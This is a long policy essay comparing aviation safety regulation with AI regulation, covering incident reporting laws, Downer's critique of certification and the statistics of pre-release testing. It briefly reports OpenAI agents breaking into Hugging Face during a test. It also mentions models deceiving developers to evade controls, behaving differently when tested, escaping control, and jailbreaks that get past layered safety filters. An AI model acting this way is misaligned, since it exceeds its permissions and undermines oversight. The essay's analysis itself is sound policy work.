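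The international system works less well than the American one. Final reports are generally due within a year, but countries publish them for only about half of the accidents they investigate under Annex 13, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The usual explanation is a shortage of expert staff. Some cases are also politically sensitive because investigators suspect the crash was deliberate. China has yet to publish a final report on the 2022 China Eastern crash. Governments would probably find an AI failure at a nationally important company at least as sensitive.

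In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara proposes requiring independent investigations of serious AI incidents and near misses. One of his examples is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by OpenAI agents that were undergoing a test. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited in scope, and they produced useful lessons but left important questions open. Under Kara's proposal, developers would have to preserve specified data, which would give investigators something like a flight recorder. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them.

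### What AI developers must report now

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's rule mainly covers illegal content. California's SB 53 added a reporting requirement in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same in January 2027.

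| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
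| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or policing | Serious incidents, as above | 2 to 15 days |

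The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models makes the vague deadline more precise. Developers who sign it promise a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. For high-risk systems, the law lets a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The reporting period starts only once the company has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, which could give companies a reason to investigate slowly.

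These thresholds miss many of the events that aviation learns the most from. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU law did not require an outside investigation or require the company to share what it learned with other developers. The United Airlines crew's near miss in 1974 would not have met most of California's triggers either, because nobody was hurt.

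None of these laws protects a reporter as the FAA protects a pilot. SB 53 shields employees with safety responsibilities from retaliation if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it exempts companies' reports from public-records requests. But it does not waive penalties for a company that reports its own violation. In the EU, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator can still act on the report, however. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the reporting duties on high-risk systems, and adds that users may sue.

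The EU also wants its incident reports both to give early warning and to hold providers accountable, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems combine learning with accountability, because fines discourage the candour needed for learning. They suggest a voluntary system like the FAA's for learning and a separate one through which citizens' complaints could lead to audits.

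Aviation has long had both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Manufacturers must report a listed defect within 24 hours and can be punished if they do not. The new AI laws are much closer to that rule than to NASA's voluntary system. Kara suggests trying safe harbours, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. Lawmakers may hesitate, because a pilot who makes an honest mistake is more sympathetic than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

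Legal protection alone does not remove the fear of reporting. The European Commission (2012) found that aviation workers feared punishment by their managers or prosecution if they reported their own mistakes. A 2014 law introduced the principle of "just culture", which protects honest errors but not gross negligence or deliberate violations. A later Commission review found that the law had produced more and better reports, though countries and companies had difficulty applying the principle. Even so, aviation seems to be ahead of some other fields. Vijayan's *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, based on a small set of interviews, found that laboratory workers, who have no such legal protection, were extremely reluctant to report incidents.

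### Data from ordinary flights

Reports depend on someone noticing a problem. Airliners also record thousands of measurements on every flight, and analysts can use them to find dangers that no pilot has noticed. If aircraft increasingly approach a particular airport too fast or badly aligned with the runway, analysts can see the trend in the data before one crashes.

A single airline has data only on its own flights and might keep a useful discovery to itself. In 1997, airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which agreed early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data. Higgins points out that airlines do not advertise themselves as safer than their rivals.

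He proposes a similar body for AI, with companies, regulators and academics as members. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers to both the company and this body. The body would also pool data that AI systems generate in use and search it for early signs of danger.

The button would be easy to add. Pooling the data would be much harder, because chatbot logs contain medical worries, business plans and other private matters that airspeed records do not. Analysts can also recognize a dangerous approach to a runway, but AI answers are harder to judge, because the same answer may help a student or a criminal. It would be more practical for companies to pool only certain records, such as attempts to get help with weapons or cases in which an agent ignored its instructions. They would also have to compete less on safety, which they use to distinguish themselves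 from their rivals.

### Common standards between countries

Airlines fly over and land in countries that did not certify their aircraft or train their pilots, and those countries need some assurance that the work was done properly. ICAO's member governments agree on common standards for matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. Each government applies the standards through its own law and must tell ICAO where its rules differ from them. ICAO audits how well governments oversee aircraft and airlines, but does not certify either itself.

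Governments enforce ICAO's standards on one another. If the FAA decides that a country's oversight falls short of them, it does not let that country's airlines open new routes to the United States. This gives a government a commercial reason to run a competent regulator, even if its voters don't care about aviation safety.

Robert Trager and colleagues adapted this idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (August 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. A government that wanted to trade would then have a reason to regulate, and the organisation would not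 need to inspect every developer itself.

The threat would be harder to carry out than the FAA's. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but a customs officer cannot tell whether someone used a forbidden model to design a shirt or write its advertising. Countries would also have to agree on what to require. ICAO had an easier start because governments in the 1940s already wanted each other's landing rights. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises how ICAO combines standards, audits and investigation, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

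### Safety management systems and Stoica's argument

Inspectors visit an airline only occasionally, and rules don't cover every danger, so a safety management system requires the airline to look for dangers itself. Before an airline starts flying to a mountain airport with a short runway, for example, its staff list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each problem is, and decide on measures such as extra training or a lower weight limit. Afterwards, they compare reports and flight data with their expectations and change the measures if necessary. A named senior executive is responsible for the system, and the regulator examines whether it works. The FAA has required airlines to have such a system since 2018. In 2024 it extended the requirement to charter operators and the main aircraft manufacturers, after Congress had called for it in response to the 737 MAX crashes.

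Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants an "AI Safety Management System" to be the centre of AI regulation. His May 2026 article, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, starts from the premise that everyone is capable of crime but the law punishes only what people do. He thinks governments should likewise judge AI systems by their conduct and give less weight to tests of what they might be able to do.

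Stoica's main reason is that tests cannot cover every use of a general-purpose model, which may work with tools invented after the regulator approved it. He would keep testing before release as a baseline and add continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Whatever is illegal for a person would also be illegal for an AI system to do or enable, and regulation would go no further. Duties would grow with a system's autonomy and reach, and companies that monitored their systems, disclosed incidents and repaired faults in good faith would have safe harbours.

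Stoica has a commercial interest in the question, as executive chairman of Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. The A320 case still supports his view of the limits of testing. But he would direct regulation at "demonstrable harms", which is closer to criminal law than to aviation's safety management. An airline must act on a hazard before it has hurt anyone, and the mountain airport's weight limit applies from the first flight.

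One objection is that some harms cannot be allowed to happen even once. Aviation could learn from crashes because each one was limited to an aircraft and whatever it hit, and the rest of the industry survived to apply the lesson. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would offer no such opportunity. Governments also impose some restrictions before anyone acts. They limit who may possess explosives or dangerous pathogens, and doctors, one of Stoica's own examples, must qualify before they treat anyone.

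Monitoring that begins after release may also come too late. Someone could steal a model before then, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that an advanced system could also escape its developer's control during development. Even a failure that stops short of disaster is useful only if people respond to it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic, doubt that the world is ready to use such warnings well.

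Stoica's argument is strongest for harms that are frequent and recoverable, such as fraud, bad advice or an agent that deletes a company's files. Reporting and continuous assessment could reduce these harms quickly, and no test before release will find them all. For rare catastrophic harms, his proposal depends on the baseline tests, and he does not specify what should happen to a model that fails them.

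## The case that aviation's safety cannot be copied

People outside aviation are drawn to certification and incident reporting because flying is so safe. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, doubts that copying these methods would make other fields as safe. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes a manager in Chinese infrastructure who told a nuclear energy forum that the kind of engineering and management that had made air travel safe could do the same for reactors. Downer replies that official tests do not explain why airliners are so reliable, and that the real explanation applies to little except airliners.

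### Why the tests should not be enough

The FAA expects each safety-critical system in an airliner to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. No company can run a test for that long, so engineers test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. Suppose an airliner can fly on either of its two engines, and each engine has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight. The chance of losing both is then one in 100 million.

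This calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, but birds fly in flocks, so when a bird hits one engine, another may well hit the second. Tests of a single engine have gaps too. Engineers fire birds from a cannon into an engine running at full power, using freshly killed ones because thawed birds have lost moisture. They still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

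Most engineering can tolerate such gaps, but systems that must be extremely reliable cannot. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes a "march of nines". To build a system that works 99.99% of the time, engineers must foresee whatever might go wrong once in 10,000 hours. For 99.999%, they must foresee what might go wrong once in 100,000 hours, and each further nine adds events ten times rarer. As the target rises, an event that nobody thought to test for eventually becomes common enough to matter. At Fukushima, for example, the safety assessments rested on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could all fail together.

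Predictions of new airliners' safety have usually been right, even though this reasoning implies that nobody should be able to certify a new airliner as safe to the required standard. Airlines fly thousands of near-identical aircraft for many years, which gives enough data to check the predictions.

Downer's explanation is that the FAA judges a new airliner's reliability from the record of earlier ones rather than from tests, whatever its paperwork suggests. Once it is satisfied that the changes will do no harm, it assumes the new airliner will be about as reliable as its predecessors. An army judges its rifles in much the same way, by how often they have failed before.

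### Stable designs, long service and refinement

This method works only if new airliners closely resemble old ones. Downer uses the term "design stability" for the industry's reluctance to adopt new shapes, materials or principles until someone else has tried them thoroughly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were expected to make aircraft lighter and cut fuel bills, but manufacturers adopted them only after air forces had used them for decades. Military aircraft serve as an unofficial test programme for the civil industry. They are far less reliable than airliners, partly because their designers take more risks.

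If the next airliner has much the same wings, engines and controls as the last, millions of flight hours on the old type are some evidence about the new one. Long service also exposes faults too rare for any test to find, and investigators can use those faults to improve later designs. After two De Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had cracked the fuselage near the corners of its rectangular openings. Pressure tests had missed the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

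Refinement depends in turn on stable designs, because most lessons are very specific. A finding about how metal fatigues around one pattern of rivets in damp, salty air is useless to a manufacturer that no longer uses those rivets. Downer also distinguishes predicting reliability from improving it. A regulator can predict how a new airliner will perform from the record of a similar predecessor, even if nobody learned from the predecessor's accidents. Making the new airliner safer also requires learning from those accidents.

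Aviation took decades to become safe, and many people died in the process. Downer, in his review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, counts 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At today's level of traffic, the same rate would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

Law can support these habits but cannot fully enforce them. A rule can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a minor modification, but someone has to decide which changes are minor. Downer argues that airliners' safety has depended on managers willing to forgo profitable innovations for reasons they could not quantify. His article followed the January 2024 accident in which a door-plug panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, apparently because someone had left out its bolts. He regards that failure as a sign that Boeing's culture had weakened. If he is right, a government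 could copy the FAA's rules without reproducing much of what made them work.

### What Concorde can prove

Concorde is Downer's test of the theory, because it broke with the standard airliner design. It cruised at more than twice the speed of any ordinary jet, which required an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They had one fatal crash in 27 years, at Paris in July 2000, but Downer counts only about 50,000 Concorde flights, against 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, and that regulators should have refused to approve it because its design was too novel. He thinks they probably would have refused if Britain and France had not invested so much money and prestige in it.

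Both of Downer's flight counts look wrong. Boeing (2003) reported that 737s had flown about 124 million hours from 1968 to April 2003, so 232 million flights would have averaged about half an hour. It also reported that a 737 took off every 5.3 seconds and that 1,200 were in the air at any moment, which implies an average flight of about an hour and three-quarters. At that length, 124 million hours come to about 70 million flights, or somewhat more if early flights were shorter. The 232 million may be flight hours up to a later date.

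His Concorde figure is probably too low. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives just under 50,000 flights for that airline alone, and the aircraft that crashed belonged to Air France. If Air France flew Concorde about as often, the aircraft had one fatal accident in roughly 100,000 flights. That is still about 35 times the worldwide rate of 2012–2016, although other airliners of Concorde's era also crashed more often than those of 2012–2016.

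Downer's comparison still holds after the corrections, but one crash is weak evidence of a rate. One fatal accident in 100,000 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate from one in 18,000 to one in four million, and the lowest rate in that range matches that of ordinary airliners in the 2010s. Concorde had no fatal accidents before the crash. The fleet was too small to show whether the regulators had judged the aircraft correctly, which supports Downer's main point more than his verdict on Concorde.

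The way Concorde failed is better evidence. The crash began when a tyre burst on take-off and a piece of it struck the wing, rupturing a fuel tank. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the Nuclear Reactor* reports that Concorde's tyres had burst on take-off four times between 1979 and 1981. Its operators therefore had a warning about 20 years before the crash, and whatever they changed was not enough to prevent it. Regulators then grounded the fleet for more than a year until its makers had modified it.

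### From reactors to AI

Nuclear engineers lack the advantages of airliner designers. About 400 commercial reactors were running in 2011. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that the American regulator requires. Reactor designs also differ greatly, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts elsewhere stressed how little those reactors resembled their own, but such differences also meant that other plants' good records proved little about the safety of their own. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on the tests and models that aviation regulators only appear to rely on.

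Downer and Ramana's *Empires built on sand* goes further and calls reactor safety assessments fundamentally implausible. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, draws the opposite lesson from aviation. He wants the nuclear regulator to copy the FAA's full-scale, pass-or-fail prototype tests, under rules that do not change retroactively, though the FAA sometimes revisits old approvals, as it did for fuel tanks in 2001. Devanney's proposal could make reactor approvals quicker and more predictable, but prototype tests cannot reveal faults that appear once in many thousands of years of operation.

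*Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to other technologies whose failure could be catastrophic, including deep-sea drilling platforms and nuclear deterrence. Applying it to frontier models is an inference, and they fall somewhere between airliners and reactors. A popular model answers more questions in a day than any test could contain, so developers collect evidence about common faults much faster than the nuclear industry can. This is some support for borrowing aviation's reporting systems.

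AI looks weakest on design stability. Developers replace their models within months, and nobody knows how much of one model's record applies to the next. Some of it probably does, because successive models from the same company often share a basic design and much of their training data. But a developer cannot correct a fault by redesigning a single part, as the designers of the Comet's successors could with the windows. It can add the failure to its tests and retrain the model, but then it has to check whether the fault is gone and whether retraining has caused others. On Downer's reasoning, the first certificates for frontier models would be closer to Concorde's than to those of a new version of the 737.

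### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Downer asks how a regulator can know that a technology is safe, while Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask what a regulator needs before it can run an approval system. Carpenter is a leading historian of drug regulation, and the paper compares AI with drugs rather than aircraft. But drug and aircraft regulators both require tests and can refuse a product on the results, so they face many of the same difficulties.

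The paper finds that drug approval works because several conditions hold. A regulator knows what it is approving, because a molecule stays the same. It knows which companies are testing drugs and can see that a trial is taking place. It knows roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have long experience of measuring liver damage and estimating how often it leads to a transplant or death. Trials include enough patients for such harms to show up in the statistics.

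Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new software, which may make it more dangerous than the version the regulator examined. It is then unclear whether the altered model needs new approval and whether incidents involving one version count as evidence about another. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may choose the product's safeguards, but it usually knows too little about the model to test it thoroughly.

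Undefined risks are the more serious obstacle. Regulators cannot assign probabilities to many of the harms people fear from AI, and they may not have imagined others. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour tend to look for dangers they have already thought of. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when stress tests of the American mortgage giants did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Regulators also have no large sample of AI catastrophes to learn from, and no well-established warning signs to use instead.

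Enforcement could fail as well. Carpenter and Ezell note that even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies it requires. It approved a group of drugs in 2008 on condition that the makers carried out 85 further studies, and five years later they had completed 26. The United States employs more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. A developer might also train a model in secret or in a country with looser rules. Secret training is easier to detect while it takes enormous computing power, because the companies that own the data centres could notice it.

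The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) made a similar complaint about the vetting that the Trump administration began in June. It argues that officials hold models back under obscure standards, and that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Regulators who cannot explain what a model must do to pass struggle to show that they did not refuse it for political reasons.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent, and they warn against reading their paper as proof that approval cannot work. American drug regulation began without requiring approval. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and take them off the market. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Statistics and clinical trials developed alongside the law. On this model, governments would start regulating AI with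 registration, reporting and shared testing standards, and use what they learned to decide whether approval could work.

Some advantages of approval do not depend on the product. Needing approval gives a company a reason to test more thoroughly and, as *Certified Safe* also argues, to keep the regulator's trust. Lighter initial rules in some countries need not lead to a race to the bottom. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but moved towards its standards.

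The gradual approach relies on regulators learning from harm, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. They suggest that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start. Regulators have the least data on those risks, however, so the paper does not resolve the hardest case.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, is more favourable to FDA-style oversight. It argues that the general-purpose models behind many AI products may pose risks at least as great as those of the most dangerous class of medical devices. That is a good reason to want strong oversight, but it does not resolve Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about whether a regulator could carry it out.

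### Too early, or too mild

Some critics think the comparison with aircraft leads to AI rules too soon. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that asking people to discuss AI safety at that point was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which had not yet been invented (Fortune, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous*, 2023).

LeCun used the turbojet differently in a May 2024 post on X. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Laughs As Meta's Chief AI Scientist Thinks It's 'Too Early'*, he wrote that it was too early to worry that AI might threaten human existence, and even more premature to regulate it. He argued that because people design and build AI, its safety depends on their design, and he noted that engineers had made turbojets reliable before they were widely used.

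History supports part of this. Nobody in 1930 could have written sensible rules for jet airliners, because nobody knew how they would fail. The first jet airliner, the Comet, had sound engines, but it had trouble with its cabin, which had to hold its pressure at the heights where jets fly best. Still, the American government was already certifying aircraft designs in 1927, ten years before the first turbojet ran. It regulated the aircraft that existed and later adapted its rules to jets.

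LeCun's objection is therefore strongest against detailed rules for superhuman AI, his main subject, and much weaker against rules for dangers current models already pose. Amodei made a similar distinction when he moved from supporting disclosure laws to asking for binding rules. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

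Other critics think aircraft are too mild a comparison, because the damage from an air crash stays local. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks of AI as potentially contagious, since people can copy a dangerous model or spread what it has helped them make. Failures could also be simultaneous, because a flaw in an AI model exists in every copy. When Airbus found that a software update had weakened the A320's flight controls, airlines could ground the affected jets. An AI developer may be unable to withdraw every copy of a flawed model, because some may be on computers it does not control.

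Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks AI may, perhaps relatively soon, become more comparable to "weaponizable nuclear materials" than to aircraft. It would then endanger humanity and not only public safety. He singles out biological attacks, which he thinks may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks because the attacker has such an advantage. Governments control nuclear materials by restricting who may possess them, whereas the FAA mainly controls what people may fly. If AI reached that stage, testing each model before release would be too late, because someone could already have stolen it.

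Both objections can be right, about different risks. Rules written today for a future superhuman system would probably miss its actual dangers, and rules modelled on aviation might still be too weak for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Amodei proposes regulating the dangers that have already appeared and preparing to tighten the rules quickly. That works if there is some warning before the worst dangers appear.

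### Approval without certainty

Supporters of certification can reply that aviation has approved new designs without a service record. Concorde first carried paying passengers in 1976 after 5,000 hours of testing, according to the aviation magazine Airways. The first jet airliners had no predecessors of their kind either. In both cases, regulators had to decide on the evidence available.

Downer would answer that the Comet and Concorde both crashed, and that Concorde's approval was a mistake. That answer still depends on a regulator having the power to refuse. If nobody can know how reliable a new design is, a regulator can refuse it for that reason or allow only limited use. Concorde's small fleet happened to have a similar effect, since it exposed few people to whatever the tests had missed.

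A regulator can also be useful without proving extreme reliability. Downer regards rigorous analysis and oversight as vital, but argues that they cannot raise reliability to the level airliners need. He thinks ordinary checks should have caught the missing bolts on the 737 MAX 9. AI developers may make many mistakes of that kind, such as forgetting to switch on a safeguard, and an inspector could find them without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

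Requiring approval may also produce the missing knowledge. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The paper suggests that the same pressure might make AI less opaque. It adds that large technology companies often treat fines as a routine cost, whereas a company that cannot sell its product has a strong motive to comply. The parallel is plausible but incomplete, because drug companies could use clinical trials, while AI developers do not yet have an equally reliable way to test for rare and severe risks.

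The danger is that officials would treat an approval as proof of safety. Downer describes how this happened with nuclear power. An American study in 1957 examined the consequences of a major reactor accident, but officials largely stopped examining them after a 1975 study rated such accidents extremely improbable. Evacuation plans assumed small leaks, and operators continued to build several reactors on one site, where a failure in one could endanger the others. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to approve a model without planning how to withdraw it, warn the public or limit the damage if the tests turned out to be wrong.

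## Whether safety can be shown before release

A regulator that asks for evidence of safety must decide how much is enough. For airliners, the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains how engineers argue that a design meets this standard and why the argument is weaker than it looks. AI developers can borrow some of the method, and they can run far more tests than an aircraft manufacturer, but they have more trouble defining a failure and predicting how people will use the product.

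### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers begin by listing the ways each system could fail and sorting them by how bad the result would be. If the cabin reading lights go out, passengers are inconvenienced. If one of several hydraulic systems stops, the crew has more work and a smaller safety margin. A failure that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, such as a complete loss of pitch control, counts as catastrophic, and the billion-hour standard applies to each such failure.

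The figure comes from rough arithmetic in the regulators' guidance. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The guidance assumes that a new airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divides that rate equally among them, which allows each one to occur once per billion hours. The 100 was arbitrary, but the accident rate came from experience. Nobody could do the same calculation for AI catastrophes, because there is no record to start from.

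A billion hours is more than 114,000 years. Even a thousand test aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years, so no manufacturer can test a design for that long.

Engineers therefore rely on multiplication, as in the earlier example of two engines. If two independent parts each fail with probability 0.0001, both fail with probability 0.00000001, so on paper, adding a spare makes failure ten thousand times less likely, with no further testing. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed this use of spare parts, known as redundancy, in 1956, when computers consisted of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Engineers soon found that redundancy let them claim reliability too high for any laboratory to measure.

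Events other than a flock of birds can also defeat this multiplication by making several parts fail together. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after it flew into volcanic ash. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. Maintenance can also cause parts to fail together. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 that had trouble with several engines on one flight because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each.

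Designers try to stop duplicate systems from failing together by keeping them apart and building them differently. For example, an aircraft may measure its height by air pressure, radar and satellite. Experiments suggest that varied designs are safer than identical ones, but less safe than multiplying their separate failure probabilities would predict. Two very different engines will both struggle with a 20-pound swan if their makers planned only for birds under four pounds.

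Adding parts can even make an aircraft more dangerous. Downer imagines an engine that has a one in ten chance of failing on each flight. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on any one engine. With two engines, the chance of disaster on a flight is about 2.8%. With four, it's about 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing has used the same reasoning, for far more reliable engines, to argue that its 777 is safer with two.

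Redundancy is least useful for software, because two copies of a program fail in the same way at the same moment. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight after its guidance computer could not handle a number that was too large and shut down. The backup computer was running the same program and also shut down.

Regulators therefore control how companies develop software instead of asking for a failure rate. Under the industry standard DO-178C, a company assigns each program one of five levels, based on the worst failure it could contribute to. At the highest level, developers must connect every requirement to the code that carries it out, test every decision in that code, and have much of the work checked by someone other than its author. They must also show what happens when equipment fails or a sensor sends bad data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics'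 *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. These requirements make errors rarer but do not measure how many remain, and an approved update contained the A320 fault of 2025.

Downer argues that the service record of similar earlier airliners makes up for these gaps. A frontier model has a much weaker record, so its developer would have to get more of the evidence from tests.

### The same sum for an AI model

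Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p trials. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total, with no second failure.

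Running three million trials is practical for a chatbot because a developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once. Unlike the aircraft in a test fleet, the copies are identical and cost little. If each trial takes a minute, 10,000 copies can finish in five hours. Testing for one failure in a billion would take the same copies about seven months. If each trial is instead an eight-hour job, such as writing and testing a piece of software, even the one-in-a-million standard takes 100 days, and developers now release new models months apart.

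Someone also has to decide whether each trial was a failure. No team can read three million conversations, so developers use other programs, often AI models, to judge them. A program that misses half of the failures doubles the number of trials needed. One that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand leaves 3,000 for people to read.

The deeper problem is that the calculation assumes the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the model. Three million rewordings of a few hundred questions provide far less evidence than three million independent trials. An airliner is approved to fly only within set limits, so its manufacturer knows roughly what to test. General-purpose models have no such limits, and three features of their use make it especially hard to draw a fair sample.

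Birds hit aircraft engines by chance, but some users deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. Tests on ordinary requests measure how often the model fails by chance, but an attacker will rewrite a refused request until one version works, then use that version repeatedly and perhaps post it online. A failure that appeared once in a million ordinary conversations could then appear nearly every time someone used that wording.

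Customers also connect models to new tools after release. A doctor may notice a wrong drug dose in a chat window, but if a hospital links the model to its prescribing system, the same mistake could reach a patient. Tests run before the link existed are poor evidence of how often that would happen.

Open-ended tasks are hard to sample. An AI agent that runs a company's advertising for a month takes thousands of steps, each depending on the ones before it, and no two companies give it the same job. Nobody has a list of all such jobs to draw a fair sample from. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

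AI developers also use redundancy. A company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, screen the requests with a second program and screen the answers with a third. If each layer independently missed one dangerous request in a hundred, all three would miss only one in a million. But a request disguised as a chemistry lesson may get past all three for the same reason, much as one ash cloud stopped four engines, especially if the company built the screens from the same model. Testing the layers together avoids assuming that they fail independently, but confirming a one-in-a-million rate would then take three million realistic attacks, and few people are skilled enough to invent them.

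Large tests are still useful. Three million clean trials are strong evidence against common failures in the situations tested, and common failures probably cause most of the harm that models do today. The trials are much weaker evidence that a model is safe against a determined attacker or in a situation the tests left out.

### Writing requirements for four dangers

Two of the obstacles in *Certified Safe* are writing a certification basis for AI and building trustworthy tests for it. Both tasks would be much harder for some of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework than for others.

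Cyberattacks come closest to an ordinary engineering test. A tester can build a copy of a company's network, tell the model to break in and automatically record whether it succeeds. A requirement could specify the network, the number of attempts and the time allowed. But owners use the same skill to find and close holes in their own systems, so limiting it would also stop them. It would make more sense to require safeguards on who may use the skill, which means checking customers as well as testing the model. The tests also need a secure environment, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

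Nobody can run a real experiment on whether an AI model helps beginners make biological weapons. Testers can instead ask whether beginners who use the model do better at a harmless laboratory task than beginners who have only a search engine, and a requirement could set the largest acceptable difference. Small trials cannot measure this difference well. If 10% of beginners succeed without the model and 20% with it, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Regulators would also have to make a political judgement about what difference is acceptable when a single success could start an epidemic.

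Safety requirements are harder to write for automated research that speeds up the other dangers, because the harm comes from the model doing the research well. Testers can measure how quickly it completes research tasks, but there is no obvious speed at which it becomes unsafe, and a limit would make the product less useful to everyone. A regulator could more easily set requirements for the developer, for example to repeat the biological and cyber tests more often as its research accelerates.

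Loss of human control is the hardest of the four to test directly. A model can obey an order to stop in every trial, but people worry about what it would do if it had both a reason and an opportunity to disobey, and a test that gave it a real opportunity would be dangerous. Requirements could instead cover the model's surroundings, which an inspector could check. The developer might have to show that it can halt every running copy within a minute, that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and that no single employee can copy the parameters.

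Some aviation rules limit the damage a failure can do. The FAA, for example, requires an engine's casing to contain the fragments of a broken fan blade, so the designer does not need to predict why the blade will break. Such protection can fail, as it did on a DC-10 designed to resist engine fragments. But regulators could write rules about an AI model's surroundings now, without anyone needing to understand how the model works internally.

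Even good requirements for these four dangers would not cover every danger. *Certified Safe* warns about "emergent capabilities", abilities that appear in sudden jumps that developers did not predict. Requirements written before training could miss them. The FAA partly addresses this problem by making a final finding that no feature makes an aircraft unsafe, even if the aircraft meets every listed requirement. An AI regulator would need a similar power.

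### Letting the developer argue its case

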